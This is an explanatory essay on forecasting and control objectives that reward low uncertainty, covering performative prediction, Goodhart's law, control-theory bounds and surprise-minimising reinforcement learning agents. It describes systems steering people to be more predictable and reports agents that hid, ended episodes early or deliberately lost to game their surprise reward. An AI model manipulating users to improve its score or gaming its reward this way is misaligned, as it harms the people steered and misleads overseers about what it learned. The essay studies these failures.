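# Objectives that minimise uncertainty, and how they can change the people a system models

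## Two ways to reduce uncertainty

Many computer systems forecast what people will do. Map services forecast traffic, video sites forecast which clip a visitor will watch, and insurers forecast which drivers will have accidents. Engineers train these systems to raise or lower a number called the objective. For a forecasting system, the objective usually measures uncertainty or error, roughly the gap between the forecast and what then happened, and training tries to lower it.

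A system can reduce its measured uncertainty about people by understanding them better or by making them easier to forecast. The second way is open to any system whose outputs reach the people it forecasts. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in 2019 that the way for a social media algorithm to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to show them what they like to click on. The phrase "optimise reality" is sometimes used in this context. It has no settled technical meaning, but the closest formal reading is that optimising a system shortens the description of its state under a chosen model.

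Whether real systems do this is an empirical question, but a short calculation shows that the score alone would often fail to reveal it.

### Entropy, variance and the scoring of forecasts

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. A draw among eight equally likely tickets carries 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the winner. A certain outcome carries none, and an outcome that goes one way 90% of the time carries 0.469 bits. A clue can leave less uncertainty than there was before, and conditional entropy is the name for the average amount that remains once the clue is in hand.

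Variance similarly measures uncertainty about a quantity. It is the average squared distance from the mean. If a yes-or-no outcome is coded as 1 or 0, with probability p of a 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.09 for the 90% case.

Entropy and variance measure how uncertain an outcome is. Forecasts are scored separately, usually by squared error or log loss. Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A 90% forecast of rain has a log loss of 0.15 bits if it rains and 3.32 bits if it stays dry.

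A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right has an average log loss equal to the entropy and an average squared error equal to the variance. Wrong probabilities raise both averages. Forecasting heads at 90% for a fair coin gives an average log loss of 1.74 bits instead of 1, and an average squared error of 0.41 instead of 0.25. Either score can therefore fall because the forecaster made fewer mistakes or found better evidence, or because the outcome itself became less uncertain.

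### The commuter

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the bus or the train to work. With no other information, a system that forecasts her choice faces 1 bit of uncertainty each morning, and its lowest possible expected squared error is 0.25.

Suppose her calendar lets the system predict her choice correctly 90% of the time, whichever way she is going. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits and the squared error is 0.09. She still splits her trips evenly. This is *learning*, where uncertainty falls because the model improves, while the behaviour it predicts stays the same.

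Suppose instead that the system cannot see her calendar but controls the ticketing app, where it makes a train ticket the default. She now takes the train 90% of the time. The system forecasts "train, 90%" every morning, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and a squared error of 0.09. This is *steering*, which reduces uncertainty by changing what happens. Both scores are the same as in the calendar case, but only the default ticket changed her behaviour.

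Counting her train trips would reveal the difference in this case, but not in every case. A system could instead toss a coin each morning, forecast whichever option the coin picks, and use reminders and offers to persuade her to follow the forecast nine times in ten. Her trips would again split evenly between bus and train, and the score would be the same as before, but the system's coin toss would determine most of her choices.

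| Case | Trips by train | Entropy of her choice | Entropy left after the forecast or clue | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Calendar | 50% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.09 |
| Default ticket | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.09 |
| Coin and reminders | 50% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.09 |

The cases differ in what she would have done without the system. If it is switched off on randomly chosen days, the calendar still predicts her trips just as well on those days, but the coin no longer predicts them at all.

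The terms learning and steering come from the study of performative prediction, meaning prediction in which using the forecast changes the thing forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the loss that a model incurs after deployment as a sum of two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here θ is the new model, φ is the model it replaced, D(θ) and D(φ) are how people behave under each, and Risk is average loss. The equation is a tautology, since it adds and subtracts the same term, but it usefully separates two ways to lower the loss. The first part is the loss against people as they were, which learning lowers. The bracket is the change in loss due to people having changed, which steering lowers.

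With the calendar, the commuter's squared errors give a first part of 0.09 and a bracket of zero. With the default ticket (counting the default as part of deploying the model), the first part is 0.41, because "train, 90%" is a bad forecast for someone who splits her trips evenly. The bracket is 0.09 − 0.41 = −0.32. The total is again 0.09, even though the model would have done worse than a blind 50% forecast against her old habits. Working out the two parts requires a record of how she behaved before, which a firm that keeps only the final score doesn't have.

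Shmueli and Tafti reach the same conclusion from ordinary statistics. The textbook decomposition splits expected squared error into noise in the outcome, bias in the model, and the model's variance from having limited data. Better algorithms and bigger datasets can reduce bias and variance but not noise, because the framework treats people's behaviour as fixed. Shmueli and Tafti describe a "predict-then-modify" strategy that drops this assumption. The system forecasts a user's behaviour some days ahead, then spends those days pushing the behaviour towards the forecast.

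Shmueli and Tafti give a fictitious example in which a platform sells driver risk scores to an insurer. The platform forecasts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving a week later. It then adjusts the volume and timing of notifications to make each driver's use match the forecast, and shows the insurer how accurate the forecasts were. The insurer wanted to avoid risky drivers, but the notifications have made some drivers in the sample riskier. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. They claim that platforms have the tools and a commercial reason to do it, and that the statistics literature had no vocabulary for it.

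### Goodhart's law

Low error is normally evidence that a system has an accurate model of the people it forecasts. That evidence fails in the commuter's case, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

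*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of Goodhart's law. The distinction matters here because two of them can occur without anyone's behaviour changing.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the highest score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. In forecasting, the model that does best out of a hundred on last month's data is ahead partly because of luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with every inexact measure.

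In the *extremal* case, the measure reaches extreme values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. A firm that sought the users it forecasts with the least error might end up with hospital patients on a fixed routine, and it could learn little about anyone else from its success with them.

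In the causal case, an intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it tracks. For example, a planner uses a good model of wind speed to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. In the simplest version, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher raises grades although the pupils have learned nothing more.

In the adversarial case, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, though the story may be a legend.

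Steering is mainly a causal Goodhart effect. The goal is to understand the person and the measure is low error, which depends on both how good the model is and how regular the person is. As long as the system has no influence on her, her regularity is constant, so a fall in error indicates a better model. Once the system can act on her, it can lower the error by making her more regular, and low error is no longer a sign of understanding. Regressional and extremal effects can also make a forecaster look better than it is, but they work by selection and don't change the person's behaviour.

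The line between causal and adversarial Goodhart is blurry. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case that fits steering almost exactly, in which an agent working under an incentive finds a cause of the measure that the designer had assumed was constant, and changes it. They classify this as a cobra effect and add that it is a form of causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" to mean that a policy (a trained rule for choosing actions) actively manipulates its measure, and by that usage a system that plans its effects on people is adversarial too. The causal reading requires only that a system acts on the thing its designers are measuring, with or without intention or a conflict of goals.

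A forum post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, likewise says that many of its cases are probably causal. One is the permanent surname. States wanted to know how many people they could tax or conscript, and they improved their estimates partly by making people take fixed names, often against local resistance. The post ends by asking readers for more cases of prediction systems making the world more predictable, which suggests that its author had found few.

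How much damage over-optimising does depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the gaps are long-tailed, meaning that very large ones are relatively common. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms it. Intuitively, when such gaps are common, the cases that score highest on the measure are mostly ones where the measure is wrong.

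*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds a general warning on this result. It calls the widespread belief that a trained model minimises its training objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. The assumption holds only if approximation error (the class of models is too limited to contain the ideal one), estimation error (the data are finite) and optimisation error (the search stops short) are all zero, and in practice none of them is. The objective is also only a stand-in for what the developer wanted, since nobody can write human preferences down in full. So there is always a gap between what the developer wanted and what the model does, and nobody can know the tail of its distribution or say in advance when further optimisation will turn harmful. The authors conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, for instance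 by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain. The mathematical results hold for particular families of distributions, and being unable to know the tail does not by itself make a bad tail likely. Maier and colleagues argue that for complicated goals the discrepancy can grow along many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained, which is plausible but not proven. They name performativity, this form of steering, as a further source of trouble, but set it aside because they judge the research too preliminary. Their paper is therefore background for the worry about steering and does not establish it.

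### The argument, premise by premise

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. The system's score depends on realised uncertainty: how outcomes turn out after the system has acted, set against its forecasts.
2. The system's outputs affect what people do or want.
3. Training, or the system's own planning, selects among those effects according to the score.
4. Steering is sometimes a cheaper way to a better score than learning.
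5. Nothing else in the objective forbids steering or makes it costly.

Therefore the system will sometimes steer people towards being more predictable.

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 together give the system an *influence incentive*, meaning only that changing a person would improve its score. Premise 3, selection, is needed to show that the system will act on that incentive. Critics and defenders often argue about different claims, with critics showing that the incentive exists and defenders pointing out that no one has caught the system acting on it. Even with all five premises, the conclusion leaves open how often the system steers people, how far, and whether anybody is worse off.

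Each premise can fail. Premise 1 fails if designers score the system only on outcomes it could not have influenced. *Performative Power* (Hardt et al., 2022) distinguishes ex-ante optimisation, which fits a model to historical data, from ex-post optimisation, which picks the model that does best after deployment, typically by running experiments on users. Only ex-post optimisation selects models partly by how they change people, and Hardt et al. note that a firm using it can steer the population towards more predictable behaviour. Historical data give less protection if an earlier system influenced the behaviour they record.

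Against premise 2, the plainest objection is that many forecasts never reach anyone who could react to them. A forecast in a sealed envelope steers nobody. Between the sealed envelope and the dominant platform there are degrees, and Hardt and colleagues measure them with *performative power*: the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm could cause. They prove that, with P for this power and L for how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data,

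loss from learning alone ≤ lowest achievable loss + 4LP

where both losses are those the firm sees after deployment. A firm with no power over people gains nothing by trying to steer them. The formula sets a ceiling on the gain, so it can clear a weak firm, but it cannot convict a powerful one. In their stylised market, two competing firms with interchangeable services are enough to bring each firm's power to zero. Real platforms are seldom interchangeable.

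Premise 3 fails if no process favours the effects on people that lower a system's error, even if the system affects people a great deal. This is the case for a model fitted once to a fixed dataset, because its later effects on users never feed back into it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions on live users and keeps what scores well, is the opposite case, and Shmueli and Tafti single it out as the natural tool for predict-then-modify. The errors that Maier and colleagues list may also prevent steering, because training that never quite finds the optimum of its objective may miss an optimum that consists of steering people.

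Whether premise 4 holds depends on how hard it is to steer people compared with learning about them. Defaults and notifications are easy to deploy, but people ignore them, resent them or switch to another app, and a system with a good calendar feed may not need them. The premise would be false in any setting where people are easy to predict but hard to influence. It is difficult to dismiss altogether because learning has a noise floor, which is the uncertainty that remains after the system has used all its clues. If the last 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the commuter's choice come from whim, a better model can't remove them, but a default ticket might. So the better a system already is at learning, the more it can gain from steering compared with further learning, unless someone gives it a new clue.

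On premise 5, hardly any deployed system has minimising error as its only objective. Other terms may discourage steering, and designers can add one on purpose, such as a penalty for changing users or a ban on certain actions. Maier and colleagues argue that this may not be easy, because the prohibition must itself be written as an imperfect formula, and a trained model may not fully satisfy even a perfect one. These are reasons to expect some steering despite the prohibition, but whether there is enough to matter depends on the particular prohibition and on how strongly the rest of the objective favours steering.

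## What it takes to make outcomes certain

Whether steering is ever easier than learning depends partly on what a system needs to make an outcome certain. Several theorems in control theory, the study of how one system keeps another in a desired state, set minimums for the number of actions and the amount of information a controller needs. These theorems were mostly developed with airports, thermostats and brains in mind, but the mathematics is the same when the controlled system is a person.

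### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates regulation with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture differ from shot to shot. These are *disturbances*, causes that tend to spoil the outcome. The bird and the gun form the system S, the hunter's brain is the regulator R, and the outcome Z is a function of both, Z = ψ(R, S).

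Conant and Ashby first score a regulator by whether the outcome belongs to a set of good outcomes (here, the shots that hit the bird), and they also mention the average size of the error. Their theorem uses the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), because it can be calculated even for outcomes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. By their definition, a successful regulator makes H(Z) as low as possible.

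"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome always responds to the same system state with the same action. Its action R is therefore a function of the state S, written R = h(S). Suppose the system has two equally likely states. In the first, the outcome is always A. In the second, the regulator tosses a coin between an action that leads to A and an action that leads to B. A then occurs 75% of the time, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. If the regulator always chose A in the second state, the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. A regulator that minimises entropy therefore mixes only actions that lead to the same outcome, and it can be simplified to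 use just one of them in each state without changing the outcome.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system and conclude that good regulation requires modelling. Critics call the title misleading. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only some good regulators, since Conant and Ashby allow that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex". The word "model" is also a problem, because a function can return the same value for every input, so a ticketing app that sells everyone a train ticket counts as a model of its customers. In the proof, the regulator's action can also depend directly on S, as if the regulator could see the state exactly. People usually build models to infer a state they can't see, and the proof doesn't include that inference.

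A further problem is that feedback controllers sense outcomes rather than their causes. A household thermostat measures the temperature of the room but can't detect the cold front that is about to change it. Conant and Ashby anticipate this, arguing that the room temperature still carries information about the weather in coded form and that the theorem holds here too. But they also report that a controller working from errors alone can never bring the entropy to zero, because it can respond only after an error occurs. Their example is a cow, whose brain generates more heat when its blood cools, but whose skin usually detects cold air first, so the body reacts before the blood temperature drops. They then concentrate on regulators that sense causes. The critics seem right that the proof doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, which acts on a slightly old temperature and doesn't detect the present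 state of everything that affects the room.

Even a regulator that satisfies every assumption may be useless. A thermostat that holds a living room at 350°F whatever the weather makes the outcome certain, so H(Z) is zero and no thermostat could score better. Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, so holding the room at 70°F would score the same. Conant and Ashby started with a set of good outcomes that would have excluded 350°F, but they dropped that set when they switched to entropy.

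Virgo and colleagues return to the idea of a good set, such as all states in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, the agent and its environment stay in the good set indefinitely. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently as sensor readings arrive. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It does cover feedback controllers. However, the observer attributes both the good set and the beliefs to the system, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. Therefore, even if a system keeps people's behaviour steady, neither version of the theorem shows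 that it understands them in any useful sense.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* concerns the number of responses a regulator has. Suppose a clinic wants every appointment to end at the same time. Patients arrive from 0 to 7 whole minutes late, and all eight arrival times are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The doctor has two responses, to give the full appointment or to cut it by one minute. If she cuts a minute whenever the patient is an odd number of minutes late, appointments end 0, 2, 4 or 6 minutes late.

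No cleverer rule gets below four ending times. Under either response, different arrival times lead to different ending times. Each ending time can therefore come about in at most two ways, one for each response, and eight arrival times need at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 ending times. In bits, the remaining uncertainty is at least 3 − 1 = 2. The general rule is

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − log₂(number of responses)

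provided that each response keeps different disturbances distinct.

To end every appointment on time, the clinic needs either eight responses (cutting anything from 0 to 7 minutes) or at most two arrival times. If a late fee makes all patients arrive either on time or one minute late, the doctor's existing two responses are enough. Halving the number of arrival times removes one bit, the same as doubling the number of responses. But extra responses are often difficult to add. The doctor would need enough slack in each appointment to cut seven minutes, and she would have to notice exactly how late each patient was. A fee requires neither, and the patients bear much of the burden. A regulator can therefore benefit from reducing the number of different things people do.

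Conant and Ashby's paper already treats people's choices as disturbances. They list "varying demands" with snow and mechanical emergencies among the disturbances at an airport, and they call the regulated system the regulator's "opponent". These terms describe positions in a diagram and leave open whether the choices are errors that anyone ought to correct.

The clinic could instead schedule every appointment to begin seven minutes after the time printed on the patient's card. All patients would be there by then, so every appointment would start and end on time, with one response and no fee. The law's limit wouldn't apply because it requires distinct disturbances, and the waiting period merges all eight arrival times into one starting time. Patients would lose a few minutes but could still arrive whenever they like within the window. A regulator that lacks responses can therefore sometimes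 add a buffer instead of restricting people.

### Forcing a choice and swapping it

Waiting is a many-to-one action, Touchette and Lloyd's term in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* for an action that sends several starting states to the same final state. A one-to-one action only rearranges the states. The two kinds need very different amounts of information.

A transport company might want the commuter, who is equally likely to choose the bus or the train, to take the train. If its app sells only train tickets, she takes the train and the full bit of uncertainty disappears, without the company needing to know anything about her. If the app can only leave her booking alone or swap it for the other option, swapping it every day turns bus trips into train trips and vice versa, so her trips still split evenly. To put her on the train every day, the app needs 1 bit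 of information about which option she booked.

| What the app can do | Information about her choice | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only train tickets | None | 0 bits |
| Swap her booking | None | 1 bit |
| Swap her booking | Calendar that is right 90% of the time (0.531 bits) | 0.469 bits |
| Swap her booking | Her actual booking (1 bit) | 0 bits |

The swaps in the table are a version of an example from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which proves a general bound:

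H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C)

X is the state before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards and C is the action. B is the most entropy that any *blind* controller, one whose action doesn't depend on X, could remove. The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action, I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C), which is how much an observer could learn about the initial state from the action. B is 1 bit for the forced ticket and zero for the swap, so in the swap the app needs at least one bit of information about the initial state for every bit of uncertainty it removes.

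The proof is short, and *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, goes through it in steps. Consider all the occasions on which the controller chose one particular action. On those occasions it did just what a blind controller that always takes that action would have done, so it removed at most B bits. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Putting these together,

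H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B = I(X; C) + B.

The cases where the controller picks a given action may have an unusual mix of starting states, so B has to be the maximum over every possible starting mix as well as every blind action.

For the worry about steering, the most important part of the bound is B. Data protection limits I(X; C), the information a system has about people, but not B. Hiding the commuter's calendar and bookings from the app would prevent a targeted swap, but the app could still sell her only train tickets. Most real interventions lie between these extremes. The default ticket in the earlier example removed 0.531 bits without any information about her.

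The bound can also be used in reverse, as evidence of how much a controller knows. If a system removes more entropy than any blind controller could, it must have used at least as much information as the excess. *Proof Explained* shows how weak this evidence can be. In its example, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player submits a guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it alone. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, so the bound shows that this player has at least 1.17 bits of information, but the player actually has 4. If a wrong guess instead randomises the string, a blind player can't remove any entropy, so B falls to zero. Testing the same player on strings that end in 1 then gives the correct figure of 4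 bits. The inference is strongest where blind action is useless, so it is much weaker for platforms that can reduce entropy blind by setting defaults or removing options.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the result as a bound on a single action that responds to the system's state. An app that deals with the same commuter every morning can gather information and act on it hundreds of times, so the bound on one morning's action does not limit what the app can achieve in a year.

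Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to infer how much information a regulator has about the world without using probabilities for the system. He measures an output's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, with the regulator switched on and switched off. Δ is the drop in complexity when the regulator is on, and M is the information that the world and the regulator share, measured as the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini proves that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the regulated output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). He concludes that a large drop makes a regulator with little information about the world exponentially unlikely.

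This conclusion looks too strong. A joint description of the world and the regulator can't be much shorter than a description of the world alone, and the world must be at least about as complex as its unregulated output. Every pair therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much it shares, so the penalty doesn't single out the ignorant regulators. The app that sells only train tickets is again the counterexample. It is a very short program that turns a complicated travel record into a trivial one, and it contains almost nothing about the traveller. Ruffini's comparison of runs with the regulator on and off is still a useful way to measure how much a system has simplified someone's behaviour, though Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and in practice one would have to estimate it with a compression program.

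### Optimisation as a shorter description

So far, only the good set in the mathematics has represented what anybody wants. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), connects goals with information by proposing that optimising a system means reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state under a chosen model. This is the formal reading of "optimise reality" mentioned earlier.

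A model that gives an outcome x the probability q(x) corresponds to a code that uses −log₂ q(x) bits for x, so probable outcomes have short descriptions. If a building plot probably has a house on it under the model, a finished house has a short description and a heap of lumber has a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the plot. The model q is a target for how the world should end up, and it need not match anyone's beliefs about how the world is now.

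The equivalence with ordinary goals takes only a few lines. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Choose any positive number α and define

q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / K

where K is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The description length of x is then

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ K − αu(x)

and its average is log₂ K − αE[u], where E[u] is the expected utility. Nothing the system does can change log₂ K. The actions that give the shortest average description are therefore exactly those that give the highest expected utility. Going the other way, any model q defines a utility function, u(x) = log₂ q(x). The argument needs K to be finite, which it is when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities. For utilities without an upper limit, Wentworth suggests measuring description lengths relative to a reference point.

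Now let p(x) be the probability with which the system actually brings about x. The average description length is known as the *cross-entropy* of p and q, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome. D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution p is from the target q and is zero only when they match.

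A thermostat example shows what each part contributes. Suppose a room can be at 68°F, 72°F or 350°F. The first two temperatures each have a utility of 10, the last has a utility of 0, and α is 1.

| Thermostat | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence from target | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies evenly between 68°F and 72°F | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 68°F | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
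| Always 350°F | 0 | 0.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

The full description length ranks the thermostats as the occupants would, with the first two tied and the oven 10 bits worse. Entropy alone ties the oven with the steady 68°F room and ranks both ahead of the room that varies. Keeping only the entropy term removes q, the only part of the formula that reflected the occupants' preferences.

Objectives that don't explicitly reward certainty can also produce it. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an optimiser with complete control over the outcome would bring about the best one every time, reducing the entropy to zero. Wentworth agreed and added that the divergence term determines which outcome that is. A powerful system with almost any goal will therefore tend to make the outcomes relevant to that goal certain. The entropy objective is unusual because any certain outcome satisfies it,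 including one that nobody wants.

A world with a short description under a chosen model doesn't have to be simple or uniform, either. Another commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, and Wentworth suggested choosing a model that gives smooth walls even longer codes. A designer could similarly write a target that favours variety in the commuter's travel, but the outcomes would have to be whole months of trips, with short codes for mixed months and long codes for monotonous ones. A code for single trips can't reward variety, because taking the option with the shorter code every day gives the lowest average code length.

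The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much a change matters, because it measures how small the target is and not how much work it takes to reach or what people lose if a system chooses the wrong one. A commenter called localdeity imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, a quarter of which someone dislikes. Avoiding the disliked states narrows the world by only 0.42 bits, however terrible they are. Wentworth replied that the small number is useful because it shows that the goal is easy to satisfy. But localdeity also pointed out that putting ten heavy rocks on the top shelf takes more work than putting them on the bottom one, although both arrangements narrow the possibilities equally.

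Scoring outcomes against a target can also fix a weakness in the Touchette–Lloyd bound. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an assistant decides whether someone goes out with an umbrella, goes out without one or stays at home. The goal is for her to be outdoors and suitably equipped. Keeping her at home every day makes the outcome certain without any information about the weather, so a score based on entropy can't show that an assistant that always meets the goal has such information. A 2026 extension of the theorem scores outcomes by their divergence from a goal. An assistant without weather information can do no better on this score than toss a coin to decide whether she takes an umbrella, which gives an average loss of 1 bit. An assistant that is always right has a loss of zero, so it must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. In general, the inequality includes a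 correction term, which can weaken the conclusion when an assistant is only partly successful.

Average log loss in forecasting is the same cross-entropy, but q is now the system's forecast and p is what people do. When a system forecasts "train, 90%" for a commuter who splits her trips evenly, its loss of 1.74 bits consists of 1 bit of entropy and 0.74 bits of divergence. Without a new clue, learning can remove only the divergence. The default ticket removes the divergence and 0.53 bits of the entropy.

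## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

A score based only on entropy is highest for any outcome that is certain, even a living room kept as hot as an oven. Researchers have trained software agents only on scores of this kind. In some simulated worlds the agents learned useful skills, but in others they hid, stood still or ended the game early.

### SMiRL

*Surprise* is another name for log loss. In *SMIRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to keep surprise low, using a method called surprise minimizing reinforcement learning (SMiRL).

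1. An episode begins, such as one game of Tetris, and the agent records the starting state.
2. A simple statistical model p estimates how likely each state is, using only the states seen so far in the episode.
3. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state s.
4. The agent receives the reward log p(s), which is higher the more s resembles what it has already seen.
5. The agent adds s to its record, refits p and acts again, until the episode ends.
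6. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that it earns more reward over a whole episode.

The policy takes the state and the current p as inputs, so training can account for how an action now will change p later. An agent can earn reward by returning to familiar states, or by staying somewhere new until it becomes familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. The inside is unfamiliar at first but soon becomes less surprising than the weather.

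The version of Tetris used here has a board of 40 cells, and p records how often each cell has been full. The agent gets less reward for filling a cell that is usually empty than for leaving it empty. Tall piles fill many such cells, so the agent gets more reward if it clears rows.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and matched an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles, and their scores got worse. In two levels of the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while those rewarded for novelty jumped off. In a haunted house with a safe room, the SMiRL agent needed an extra reward for exploring to find the way in. Once trained, it encountered more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors, but much less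 later as a result.

These worlds suit the method because things go wrong in them unless the agent does something useful. Berseth and colleagues checked this by comparing SMiRL with random play. In Tetris, the estimated entropy of the states was 5.2 with SMiRL and 17.1 with random moves. In the Atari game River Raid, it was 274.9 with SMiRL and 269.1 with random moves, so the agent failed at its own objective there. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

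An appendix reports that agents in the Doom levels learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode starts from a familiar state. In Tetris, an agent could quickly stack its pieces in one tower and lose. The researchers made the Doom character invulnerable during training and changed Tetris so that a loss cleared the board without ending the episode. The agents' skilled play therefore depended partly on people blocking an easier way to avoid surprise.

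### Finding hidden objects and stopping them

An agent that sees only part of its world can also easily avoid surprise by looking at a part where nothing happens. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues built a small world called TwoRoom to study this. One room is empty and the other contains moving dots. The agent sees only the cells around it and can permanently stop a dot within view by "tagging" it. A SMiRL agent that treated its view as the whole state often stayed in the empty room.

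The IC2 method gives the agent a learned model of the hidden state. The model maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution that covers objects out of view. In the paper's example, a goat wanders out of sight and the agent becomes unsure where it is. An agent rewarded for steady beliefs should first look for the goat and then build a fence around it.

The IC2 reward at each step is

−D(q‖q̄)

where q is the current belief, q̄ is the average of all beliefs so far in the episode and D is the divergence used earlier to compare an outcome with a target. An agent whose model contains no moving objects has no reason to look for any, so a separate policy explores wherever the model is inaccurate and collects the data to improve it.

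Rhinehart and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. A *stability* reward favours beliefs that are likely under the average belief. A *certainty* reward favours being sure at each moment, and an *information* reward favours observations that make the agent surer. The table shows averages over 150 test episodes per method.

| Trained on | Dots stopped, small world | Dots stopped, large world | Time a bouncing box was captured | Doom monsters killed per episode |
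|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Stability plus information | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Stability | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on its view | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert with full access to the state or game score | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

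IC2 killed as many monsters as an agent trained on the game's own score. In the large world, it stopped about twice as many dots as random actions did. The small world is a weaker test because random actions stopped 61% of the dots there. SMiRL did worse than random actions on every measure because its agents tended to hide.

The agents trained with the information reward come closest to learning about things without steering them. In Doom, they turned until a monster was near and then kept it in view because its movements were hard to predict. They killed almost no monsters. Adding the stability reward led agents to pin the box between themselves and a wall, where it kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this remaining movement continued to earn the information reward.

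The formula for IC2 doesn't fully explain its success. Suppose a dot can be in either of two places. The penalty is zero if the agent has stopped the dot from the start, because q and q̄ both put all their weight on one place. The penalty is also zero if the agent has no idea where the dot is for the whole episode, because both stay at 50–50. The stability reward does favour the stopped dot, by 1 bit per step, yet agents trained on it stopped no dots in the large world. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's advantage in the Doom task to exploration, since IC2's formula includes a bonus for uncertainty that the stability reward lacks. So what an agent learns can depend on how training goes as much as on which behaviour would score best.

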